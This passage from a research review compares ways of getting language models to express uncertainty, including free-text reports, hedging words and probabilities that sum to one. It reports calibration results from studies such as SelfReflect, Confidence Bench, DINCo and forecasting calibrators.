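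The plain request also produced six themes that Mason did not find in the structured lists: language ambiguity, pragmatic truth, observer-dependence, incompleteness, the choice of logical framework, and change over time. Mason regards these as questions to settle before an evaluation begins, and therefore as irrelevant to the scores. Mason argues, for example, that the ambiguity of "rain" and "tomorrow" no longer matters once their meanings are fixed.

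But the prompt did not specify those meanings, and they affect the answer. A few drops in one part of New York are more likely than measurable rain at the city's official weather station. For John's height, the unclear meaning of "tall" is the main source of uncertainty. The answer for the liar sentence depends on the logical framework, because some logics give the sentence no truth value and others make it both true and false. Mistral's structured reply for that sentence listed "Formal system dependency" with a severity of 0.8, which looks very much like one of the themes reported to be absent.

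The comparison also favours the structured prompt because its own replies supplied the ten reference themes. Finding those themes again can't show what those replies missed. Only the six new themes could, and Mason counts their absence as a success. A fairer test would have independent coders decide which concerns are relevant to each statement before seeing any replies.

### Comparing descriptions with the model's own answers

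Researchers can check a model's description of its uncertainty without knowing the correct answer by asking the same question many times and comparing the description with the answers. Suppose a model usually names Paris as the main city of France but sometimes names Marseille or Toulouse. An accurate description of its uncertainty would mention all three and put Paris first. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a score called SelfReflect.

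The score compares a model's description of its possible answers with 50 answers drawn from that model. A second model predicts a hidden word in another of the first model's answers, once after reading the description and once after reading the 50 answers. If the description contains the same information as the answers, the two predictions should match. The score is the average distance between them, so lower is better. In 94.2% of cases, a complete summary scored better than one that left out some possibilities or details. The score also agreed with people's majority preferences nearly as well as people agreed with one another (0.69 against 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement).

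Kirchhof and colleagues then compared four ways of answering. In the simplest, the model gave its usual answer with no mention of uncertainty. The table shows scores, multiplied by 1,000, for some of the models.

| Model | Usual answer only | Description of possible answers | Description after reasoning | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
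| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking these models to describe their uncertainty worked no better than letting them answer without mentioning it, and often worked worse. One reason is that models invented alternatives. On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B offered several possible answers after reasoning, even though its sampled answers all agreed. Its usual answer had the opposite fault on 46% of questions, giving one option when the samples contained several. Models trained for long reasoning did no better. Summarizing sampled answers worked because the model could read the alternatives instead of guessing them, but it took about three times as long as giving one answer.

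These were open models from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones may describe themselves better. The score measures agreement with the model's own answers, not with the facts, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores well for stating it without any doubt.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) apply a similar check to reasons. They had GPT-5.4-nano forecast each of 59 basketball games nine times. They also asked it to name in advance the factual questions that its forecasts would disagree on and that could change the predicted winner. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, it suggested free-throw performance. One question the forecasts actually disagreed on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

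The researchers grouped questions with the same meaning and found that 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual points of disagreement. When they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" among the questions, the average was 39.2%, so the model's predictions did worse than chance. Two halves of the actual disagreements overlapped with each other 3.4 times as much as the predicted disagreements overlapped with the actual ones. Asking for more specific predictions left the overlap at about 17%, and three other model families showed a gap in the same direction.

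Reber and colleagues used one small model to judge which questions had the same meaning, and they counted trivial and decisive disagreements equally, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But they included two baselines, a shuffle and a comparison within the same source, which readers need to interpret the overlap of 13.4%. Mason reports values of 6% to 10% without either baseline.

### Whether stated reasons affect the uncertainty

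A reason can sound relevant without affecting the model's answer. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* by adding a random adjective or adverb to a claim or its evidence. They measured how much the extra word changed the entropy of the model's probabilities for the verdicts supported, refuted and neutral. Accurate explanations should mention words that change the entropy more often than words that don't.

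When Sun and colleagues only prompted models to explain their uncertainty, the correlation was negative in all six combinations of model and dataset, from −0.03 to −0.13, meaning that the explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than unimportant ones. The researchers then used the model's internal attention weights, which govern how strongly it links words in a text, to find the passages that mattered most to its verdict. Giving the model these passages and steering its attention towards them raised the correlation to as much as 0.10, which is still very weak. The test covers only reasons that repeat the inserted word, so it would miss a correct explanation that used different words.

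People may like such explanations even when they are inaccurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites fact-checking research in which people judged explanations of uncertainty more helpful than a verdict with a number alone. A fact-checker can use a helpful explanation to decide which documents to compare, then confirm that they conflict. The reader has much less to check the explanation against when it concerns the star statement or a private forecast.

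### What "likely" means

Free text often contains short expressions of probability, such as "likely" or "possibly", and these are easier to turn into numbers than a list of reasons is. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a percentage for each of 11 expressions, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but usually gave somewhat higher numbers. The gap was largest for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people.

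Neither people nor the models give opposite words probabilities that add up to 100%. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" total 85%, and the models' total about 96%. Converting "unlikely to be true" into a number can therefore give a different result from converting "likely to be false" and subtracting that number from 100.

Petridis and colleagues also measured how much information is lost when a model converts a percentage into words and then, in a separate conversation, converts the words back. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Llama 3 8B was off by 27.7, worse than the 25 points expected from always answering 50%. So the stronger models use these words consistently when conversion is their only task.

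Readers' interpretations of hedged answers add more uncertainty. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked people for the lowest and highest confidence that each of 560 hedged answers could express. The ranges averaged 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers gave lower values than most other groups to phrases meant to express high certainty, so translating a phrase can change the confidence it conveys.

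Terranova and colleagues used these ranges to convert models' hedges into probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, the converted hedges were better calibrated than percentages the models stated directly, but token probabilities were better calibrated than both. The comparison between hedges and percentages is less direct because the study scored hedges as spreads of probability and percentages as single values. When models answered without a list of options, the hedges had an ECE of 0.49, meaning that confidence and accuracy differed by an average of almost half the scale. The study tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial models.

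### Whether hedges follow uncertainty

A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative if it always used the word for the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use hedges this consistently. They measured confidence in a sentence by checking how often the model's other sampled replies contradicted it, then calculated the average confidence for each hedge.

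These averages predicted confidence fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, with an average error of 0.11 for GPT-5. On other datasets the error rose to 0.26, so "perhaps" could express a different level of confidence on a science question than on a history question. For most models, the order of hedges by confidence seemed similar across tasks, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3 32B, the correlation between the orders fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge.

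The models in that study had instructions to hedge when uncertain. Sadi and colleagues tested five open models without such instructions, using 142 factual questions and versions of them with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification on, or declined to answer, 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, but only 5.7% of those answers mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it.

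Only 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1% of right ones. Hedging separated the two barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged caution. Even so, the results contrast sharply with the responses to Mason's plain request, since models that can write a page of limitations when asked seldom mention the relevant one unprompted.

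Training can make a model's hedges match its confidence more closely. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches levels of confidence to phrases, using published averages of how people interpret those phrases, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that this training improves hedging. The goal is what *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls faithful uncertainty, meaning that the confidence a reader would take from the wording matches how consistently the model repeats the claim. A model can meet this goal and still be poorly calibrated, since it can repeat a false claim consistently and state it firmly.

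### What each format keeps

| Format | Reasons | Kind of uncertainty | Comparing replies | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced allocation | None | Mostly merged under "uncertain" | Easy under one prompt | Needs a rule for when "uncertain" is right |
| Independent scoring | None | Can show conflict, but not reliably | Easy, but depends heavily on the prompt | None without converting the scores |
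| Single probability | None | None | Easy | Direct, if the outcome is known |
| Hedging words | None | None | Rough, because readers and tasks differ | Possible after conversion |
| Free-text report | Yes, but they may not be what affected the answer | Can describe several at once | Needs careful coding | None without a separate number |

A prompt can ask for both a number and a written explanation. For example, it could define rain as a measurable amount at one weather station before midnight, then ask for a single probability and a short account of what might change that probability. Researchers could score the probabilities over many days, and a reader could use the account to decide whether to wait for a newer forecast. For the liar sentence, a written explanation is enough, because no outcome could show that a probability was right.

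However, adding text can change the number. When Petridis and colleagues asked for a short explanation with each percentage, most models gave steadier numbers, but the differences between models grew. A calibration result for probabilities given alone may therefore not apply to probabilities given with reasons, so researchers would have to test the combined prompt separately.

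## Tests with known answers: does summing to one improve calibration?

In most tests with an answer key, the model gives a single probability that its best answer is correct. In others, it divides a total of 1 among rival answers, which resembles forced allocation. The fixed total usually improves calibration, mainly on hard questions, where a single probability tends to be much too high. But "true", "uncertain" and "false" often aren't mutually exclusive, as rival answers are.

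### One probability for one answer

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private to keep them out of training data. A quarter of the questions require picturing a physical scene, a quarter are calculations, and a quarter ask for an exact word from a well-known text. The rest are "unknowable", such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. For each question, the model chose one of four answers and gave the percentage chance that its answer was right. They told the models in the prompt that 25 means a random guess.

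A model that guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use this as their baseline, and five of the 15 models did worse. The comparison is misleading for models that are more accurate than guessing. A model that always stated its own accuracy p would have a Brier score of p(1 − p). The last column below gives this figure for some of the models, so the difference between the last two columns shows how much each model's confidence adds to knowing its overall accuracy.

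| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score from always stating that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
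| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the random baseline, yet its confidence was informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored the same by stating 69% every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better by stating one fixed percentage, because nearly all its percentages were close to 25% or above 80%, and many of the high ones were wrong. The volunteer's confidence was the most informative, but there was only one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question.

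The unknowable questions show that a model can express ignorance without an "uncertain" option. With four answers and no information, the right probability for each answer is 25%, and we can check this against the answer key. The better models assigned about 25% on these questions but were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. Some of the wrong options were probably easier to rule out than the question-writer intended.

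These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and their successors may do better. But newer models did not always do better in the test. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, behind older Gemini 2.5 models.

### Confidence that doesn't follow difficulty

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan beforehand. Across six sets of questions, the models' confidence in their favoured answers averaged 88%, and their accuracy was 79%.

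The average hides errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles and on judging whether a given answer was made up, and most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they were usually right. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and find it in people too. Some of the effect is unavoidable if confidence tracks accuracy only roughly, because confidence then changes less than accuracy as questions get harder.

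Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty without changing the topic. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability for any guess, so the researchers can compare the model's stated probability with it without waiting for an outcome.

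When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The stated probability rose as the task got easier, but by much less than the real probability did.

The researchers also measured how quickly overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope near 1 means that a model states about the same confidence however hard the task is, and a slope near 0 means that its confidence falls about as much as its chance of being right. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. The average was 0.732 for the six chat models and 0.168 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models also had a much lower ECE on LifeEval, 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models.

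Some of these results come from multiple-choice questions, where the prompt asked for the probability of every option and the researchers divided the numbers by their total if they didn't add up to 1. The logic puzzles used this format and still showed overconfidence, so a fixed total doesn't by itself prevent it.

Small models can fail in a more basic way, by stating nearly the same confidence every time. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven models released in 2024 or early 2025. Each had 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly, but on average they stated a confidence of 95% or more in 91.7% of their replies. Two never stated a confidence below 50%.

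AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so the few lower figures contained some information. Questions that more of the models got wrong also tended to get lower average confidence. Cacioli concludes that the models have usable information about difficulty, but that the numbers they write reflect little of it. The preregistered test used one short prompt and always took the model's most probable next word, so other prompts or settings might produce more varied numbers.

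Cacioli also tried ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but the results were worse, and accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models. This was probably because the prompt asked the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" before they had given one, and many apparently returned a category without answering the question. Researchers who change the format of a confidence question should therefore check that the model still does the original task.

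### Dividing 1 among all the answers

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models to reason about every candidate answer and assign them probabilities that sum to 1. They took the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, and that probability as its confidence. They compared this method with asking for one answer and one confidence figure, and with asking for the two best guesses and a probability for each.

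They also removed the requirement that the ratings sum to 1 but still asked the model to rate every answer. In a further version, they divided each of these unrestricted ratings by their total. For example, if a model rated four options 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the total would be 2, and its confidence in the first would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. The table shows GPT-4.1's averages on three multiple-choice tests.

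| Request | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, one confidence figure | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.648 |
| Two guesses, total free | 0.178 | 0.197 | 0.734 |
| All options, total free | 0.223 | 0.236 | 0.680 |
| All options, total free, divided afterwards | 0.109 | 0.159 | 0.750 |
| All options, model must reach 1 | 0.136 | 0.163 | 0.760 |

Asking the model to rate every option reduced ECE by 0.040. Also telling it to make the ratings sum to 1 reduced ECE by a further 0.087, and having the researchers divide the ratings by their sum instead worked slightly better. Accuracy stayed between 70% and 72%. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the fixed total, whether the model or the researchers imposed it. Discrimination also improved, which a uniform cut in confidence could not have achieved.

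A fixed total helps because it stops confidence from being too high on average across the options. If exactly one of four options is right, a quarter of all the options in a test are right, and confidence figures that sum to 1 also average a quarter. But the figure for the option the model rates most likely can still be too high. A model that always answers (1, 0, 0, 0) satisfies the rule and is overconfident whenever its accuracy is below 100%.

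The results for the three tests differ considerably. The first and third contain medical questions, and the second covers many subjects.

| ECE of GPT-4.1 | MedQA, about 94% right | MMLU-Pro, about 80% right | MedXpertQA, about 40% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence figure | 0.053 | 0.172 | 0.564 |
| All options, total free | 0.032 | 0.164 | 0.472 |
| All options, divided afterwards | 0.084 | 0.129 | 0.115 |
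| All options, model must reach 1 | 0.073 | 0.045 | 0.290 |

On MedXpertQA, GPT-4.1's single confidence figures were almost as badly calibrated as if it had stated 100% every time. That would have given an ECE of 0.583, since the model got 41.7% of the questions right under that prompt. Both ways of making the probabilities sum to 1 improved calibration a great deal. On MedQA, where the model was nearly always right, both made calibration worse than a single figure did, probably because they moved confidence from correct answers to alternatives that warranted little.

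Division had the better average only because of MedXpertQA. On the other two tests, GPT-4.1 was better calibrated when it worked out the distribution itself. Wang and colleagues explain that models give similar ratings to all the options on very hard questions, so dividing by the total produces low confidence, which is well calibrated when accuracy is also low. Whether arithmetic can replace the model's own reasoning therefore depends on how hard the questions are, which the averages don't show.

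A distribution can add up to 1 and still be a poor description of what a model knows. Wang and colleagues tested the small model Qwen3-4B on MedXpertQA and scored its whole distribution with the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2. It scored 1.190. Giving each of K options the same probability always scores 1 − 1/K, which is less than 1, so the model would have done better by treating all the answers as equally likely.

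The advantage was smaller for the newer GPT-5 mini, which reasons at length. Across the three multiple-choice tests and two tests with open questions, requiring a distribution instead of a single confidence figure lowered its ECE from 0.154 to 0.104, and GPT-4.1's from 0.268 to 0.122. GPT-5 mini had less room to improve because its single figures were already better calibrated.

### "None of the above"

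On an open question, the model has to generate the candidate answers itself. If it generates only one diagnosis for a patient and its probabilities must total 1, that diagnosis gets a probability of 1 however weak the evidence is. Wang and colleagues therefore told models to list fewer than five answers and always include "None of the above". The model can then give the diagnosis 0.4 and leave 0.6 for everything it hasn't listed.

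The tests used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and a set of clinical cases. Removing the "None of the above" option raised GPT-4.1's average ECE from 0.100 to 0.126. Qwen3-4B's average rose from 0.331 to 0.501, and its ECE on HotpotQA alone rose from 0.322 to 0.594. Removing the option worsens calibration more for the small model, which is less likely to have the right answer on its list.

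"None of the above" differs from the "uncertain" option in forced allocation because it can be checked against an answer key and never overlaps with a listed answer. Both models tended to give it more probability when they were less confident in their main answer, as one would hope. But the calibration scores on these open questions cover only the main answer, so they don't show whether "None of the above" is right 60% of the time when a model gives it a probability of 0.6.

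The method fails when a model has no real alternatives to consider. The steps of a mathematics problem usually lead to one result, and the model has little basis for proposing others. On olympiad problems, asking Qwen3-4B for a distribution instead of a single confidence figure reduced its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and raised its ECE from 0.239 to 0.305. Training the model on mathematics, with rewards for correct answers and accurate confidence, raised accuracy to 74.0% and reduced ECE to 0.205, but someone who is only prompting an ordinary model can't add that training.

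### Asking about rivals separately

A model can also make its probabilities sum to 1 by adjusting only those of the less likely options. Wang and colleagues print the reasoning behind one distribution, for a question about advertising rules with nine options. The model first gave its top answer 0.60, and the total came to 1.15. It then cut five of the other options from 0.05 to 0.02 each and left the top answer at 0.60. Dividing every probability by the total would have reduced the top answer to 0.52.

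Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, object to joint prompts because a model shown all the candidates together can make its probabilities consistent by "simple arithmetic". Researchers then can't use inconsistency as a warning sign. Their method, DINCo, asks about each claim in a separate prompt, without the model's other answers, and then divides by the sum of the probabilities.

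Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that has no information about Kang Ji-hwan. It outputs a 60% probability that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, a 60% probability that he was born in 1990. He can't have been born in both years, so the two probabilities should total at most 100%. The total of 120% shows that the model is accepting whatever year the prompt suggests, a tendency they call suggestibility.

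Dividing by the total gives 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5 for each year. That is still high, because the calculation includes only two of many possible years. If the model also stated 60% for 1975, 1985 and 1995, the total would be 3.0 and the confidence in each year would fall to 0.2. For a claim c and a set C containing c and its rivals, the formula is

adjusted confidence in c = stated confidence in c / max(1, total stated confidence over C).

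The "max" keeps the method from raising confidence. If a model gives one year 20% and another 10%, the low total may well reflect a high probability that neither is right, so the first year stays at 20% instead of rising to 67%.

The formula assumes that suggestibility inflates all the rival claims by the same factor. This can be wrong when a model knows the answer. Suppose it gives the correct year 95%, and gives a wrong year 30% just because somebody asked about it. Dividing by the total of 125% reduces the correct year to 76%, although only the 30% was a mistake.

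Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, using the token probability of "Yes" as the rating. The ten ratings added up to more, on average, for questions that the model had answered incorrectly. A prompt that required them to sum to 1 would have removed this information about errors.

The effect on calibration is easiest to see in a test that used stated percentages on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions meant to challenge leading models. In the joint version, the model gave ten guesses with probabilities in response to one prompt. In the separate version, the researchers kept those guesses but discarded the probabilities, asked the model about each guess individually, and normalized the new probabilities. Full DINCo averages the result with the share of repeated answers that agree with the model's main answer.

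| Method | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten guesses rated together | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Guesses rated separately, then divided | 0.213 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.595 |
| Full DINCo | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

Collecting separate ratings and dividing them by their sum greatly improved calibration but made little difference to discrimination. This fits the idea that the method mostly lowers inflated numbers. When the researchers used token probabilities on an easier set of trivia questions, division improved both calibration and discrimination for all four small models they reported on.

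These results don't settle whether separate prompts are better than forced allocation, because the joint prompt asked for a probability between 0 and 1 for each guess but did not specify a total. This makes it closer to Wang and colleagues' requests with a free total than to their request for a distribution. A fair comparison would give the same model the same questions and candidates in two ways: once with an instruction to make the probabilities sum to 1, and once in separate prompts, dividing each answer by their total afterwards.

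DINCo also needs the rival claims to exclude one another. "York" and "York, England" are the same answer to the question of where someone was born, so counting both would nearly halve the model's confidence in a correct reply. DINCo therefore uses a second language model to detect whether claims contradict or imply one another, and gives less weight to claims that overlap. For Qwen3-8B, dividing by the total reduced ECE from 0.240 to 0.171 with this check, but raised it to 0.358 without the check.

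The method also works on single claims, which are closer to the statements in a true/uncertain/false prompt. For each claim in a biography, the model wrote similar but false versions and rated them separately. Division alone reduced ECE from 0.433 to 0.191 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.527 to 0.123 for Gemma 3 4B.

### How far separate ratings exceed 100%

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how large these totals become in six open models. They showed each model a multiple-choice question with one of its four options as the answer, asked how confident the model was in that answer, and repeated this for the other three options. Only one option is right, so the four figures should total 100%.

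The prompt presented the answer either as the model's own reply or in the user's message. The average total was 198% to 315% for answers presented as the model's own and 135% to 243% for answers presented as the user's, depending on whether the researchers measured confidence with token probabilities, percentages or verbal ratings. A total of 315% means an average confidence of 79% in options that are right 25% of the time.

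The models were more confident in an answer because it appeared to be theirs. The percentages they stated were an average of 18 points higher for the six open models and 11 points higher for GPT-5.2. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting a model's answer in the user's message before asking about it. This reduces the excess over 100%, but even the lowest average total was 135%.

The probabilities for an ordinary factual question can thus sum to more than one because of the way someone asks. These questions are neither paradoxical nor morally contested, and each has one correct answer. Their totals exceed one because a model assigns too much probability to several incompatible answers, whereas Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache read similar totals as a sign of conflict or of more than one kind of uncertainty. Unlike these tests, their prompt collects all three scores in a single reply,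 where the model can adjust one to fit another.

### Can the model verify it, and can it refute it?

A researcher can also ask separately about the two sides of one claim. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, call this bilateral factuality evaluation. One prompt asks the model whether it can verify a claim, and another asks whether it can refute it. The four possible combinations match Belnap's four values:

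| | Can refute | Cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Can verify** | Contradictory | True |
| **Cannot verify** | False | Not known |

A model asked whether America was discovered in 1492 could neither verify nor refute the claim, because people disagree about who discovered America. A single "uncertain" option would group this case with claims that the model both verifies and refutes.

The researchers tested six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 4 families on two sets of 400 question-and-answer pairs, half of them correct. They counted a verdict only if the model verified the claim and couldn't refute it, or refuted it and couldn't verify it. They compared this method with a single prompt asking whether the answer was true or false. The scores below are macro-F1 for the three larger models. Macro-F1 combines how many true and false claims a judge finds with how often its verdicts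 are right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Test | Single prompt, all claims | Two prompts, decided claims only | Share of claims decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, hard science questions | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |

The higher scores don't show that using two prompts is more accurate, because they leave out about 40% of the claims, while the single prompt's scores cover all of them. Macro-F1 is close to ordinary accuracy when half the claims are true, which allows a rough estimate of the two-prompt score on all the GPQA claims. If a coin toss decided the claims left out, that score would be about 0.59 × 0.70 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.62, slightly below the single prompt's 0.633.

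The undecided claims seem to be the hard ones. If the single prompt did as well as the two prompts on the decided GPQA claims, it must have been right on only about 54% of the undecided ones, which is little better than guessing. Separate questions can therefore help to identify claims that a person should check. A single confidence figure with a cut-off could also identify them, and comparing the two methods at the same share of decided claims would show which works better.

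The larger models both verified and refuted about 30% of the claims (a contradictory verdict), and did neither for about 11% ("not known"). The balance varied greatly between model families. In a breakdown of SimpleQA by topic, the GPT models gave contradictory verdicts on 59.0% of claims and "not known" on about 0.1%. For the Claude models, the figures were 19.6% and 30.4%. Since the claims were the same, these differences come from the models and how they respond to the prompts, and a contradictory verdict doesn't show that real-world evidence conflicts.

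Bilateral evaluation also produces no probabilities, so calibration doesn't apply to it directly. Researchers could test calibration by asking for a probability in each prompt.

### From rival answers to true, uncertain and false

None of these studies asks a model to divide a probability of 1 among "true", "uncertain" and "false" and then scores the result for calibration. Michael and colleagues did get 54 replies of "maybe" or "I'm not sure", but they left them out because their plan had no rule for scoring them.

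The findings about rival answers apply most directly to "true" and "false", which are also mutually exclusive and can be checked against an answer key. A researcher could ask a model for the probability that a statement is true in one prompt and the probability that it is false in another. If the model gives 0.7 and 0.6, the answers are inconsistent because they add up to 1.3. Dividing 0.7 by 1.3 gives a probability of 0.54 for "true".

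"Uncertain" shouldn't go into the same total if it means that nobody knows the answer. Suppose the model rates "uncertain" at 0.9 in a third prompt. Dividing by the new total of 2.2 gives "true" only 0.32, even though the model rated "true" above "false". DINCo's results without its overlap check show how harmful this kind of division can be.

The gains may also be larger on multiple-choice questions than on true/false statements. A list of birth years shows the model specific alternatives to 1980. "False" covers all of them without naming any, so a model could write 0.95 and 0.05 without evaluating any other year. In the biography test, DINCo avoided this problem by having the model write the alternatives itself.

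Adding "uncertain" could lower ECE without improving the model's judgement. If a reader splits I equally between true and false, the probability of truth is T + I/2, which must lie between I/2 and 1 − I/2. When I is 0.5, that range is 0.25 to 0.75. Suppose a model gives 98% for claims that are true 70% of the time. If it moves half of its probability to "uncertain" and keeps the rest in the same proportion, its answer becomes (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), which converts to 0.74. The calibration gap falls from 28 percentage points to 4, but a researcher could get the same result by asking for a single probability and moving every answer halfway towards 50%.

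A direct test would need to rule out that explanation. Researchers could ask the same model about true and false statements of varying difficulty, requesting a single probability, a true/false pair, and probabilities for "true", "uncertain" and "false" that must sum to one. They would fix the rule for converting "uncertain" before collecting replies. They would then move the single probabilities towards 50% by the same average amount and compare them with the converted ones. If the forced allocation still had the better Brier score, the model would be using "uncertain" for the right statements.

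## Tests when the answer is not yet known: forecasts, consistency and decisions

Researchers can test the probabilities that a model gives even when they don't know the answer. They can check whether a probability is consistent with the model's other answers, and whether it predicts what the model does when it has to make a choice. These checks work even for claims that may never be settled, such as one about the number of stars. For a forecast of tomorrow's rain, researchers can also wait for the outcome.

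### Waiting for the outcome

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, collected 11,355 yes/no questions, mostly about politics or economics, from Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts, and Polymarket, a betting market whose prices work as probabilities. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on the 1,614 questions that closed between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended.

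The prompt required a probability between 0 and 1 "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES". A model that couldn't answer was supposed to give the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. This makes every reply easy to score, but a reader can't tell whether a reply of 0.2 is a considered forecast or a base rate from a model that couldn't answer.

To separate such cases, Dai and colleagues trained a second, much smaller model, the calibrator. It reads the question and the first model's forecast, and produces a distribution over the event's probability. The basic form is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β:

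mean m = α / (α + β), variance = m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1).

Beta(25, 25) and Beta(1, 1) both have a mean of 0.5. The first has a standard deviation of 0.07, so it represents a well-supported 50%. The second is flat from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29, and represents ignorance. As in subjective logic, new evidence would move the second mean much further than the first.

A calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide the distribution should be. Dai and colleagues point out that Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both put the chance of "yes" at 0.6, so they get the same score whatever happens. They confirmed the problem with artificial data. When the true distribution was Beta(50, 10), training on outcomes produced Beta(1.4, 0.4), which has roughly the right mean but is far too wide.

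They therefore also trained the calibrator on human forecasts, using the spread of individual forecasts on Metaculus and price movements on Polymarket. Adding simulated forecasts to the artificial data improved the estimate to Beta(44.8, 9.1). However, the simulated forecasters drew their answers from the true distribution, which real crowds may not do. On real questions, the calibrator learns to predict how much people would disagree or how much a price would move, which may differ from how uncertain the answer is given the evidence.

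The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4. Platt scaling is a standard correction that applies one fitted curve to every forecast.

| Forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Average of three stated probabilities | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.736 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.732 |
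| Calibrator trained on outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 |
| Always 17% (calculated) | 0.141 | about 0 | 0.5 |

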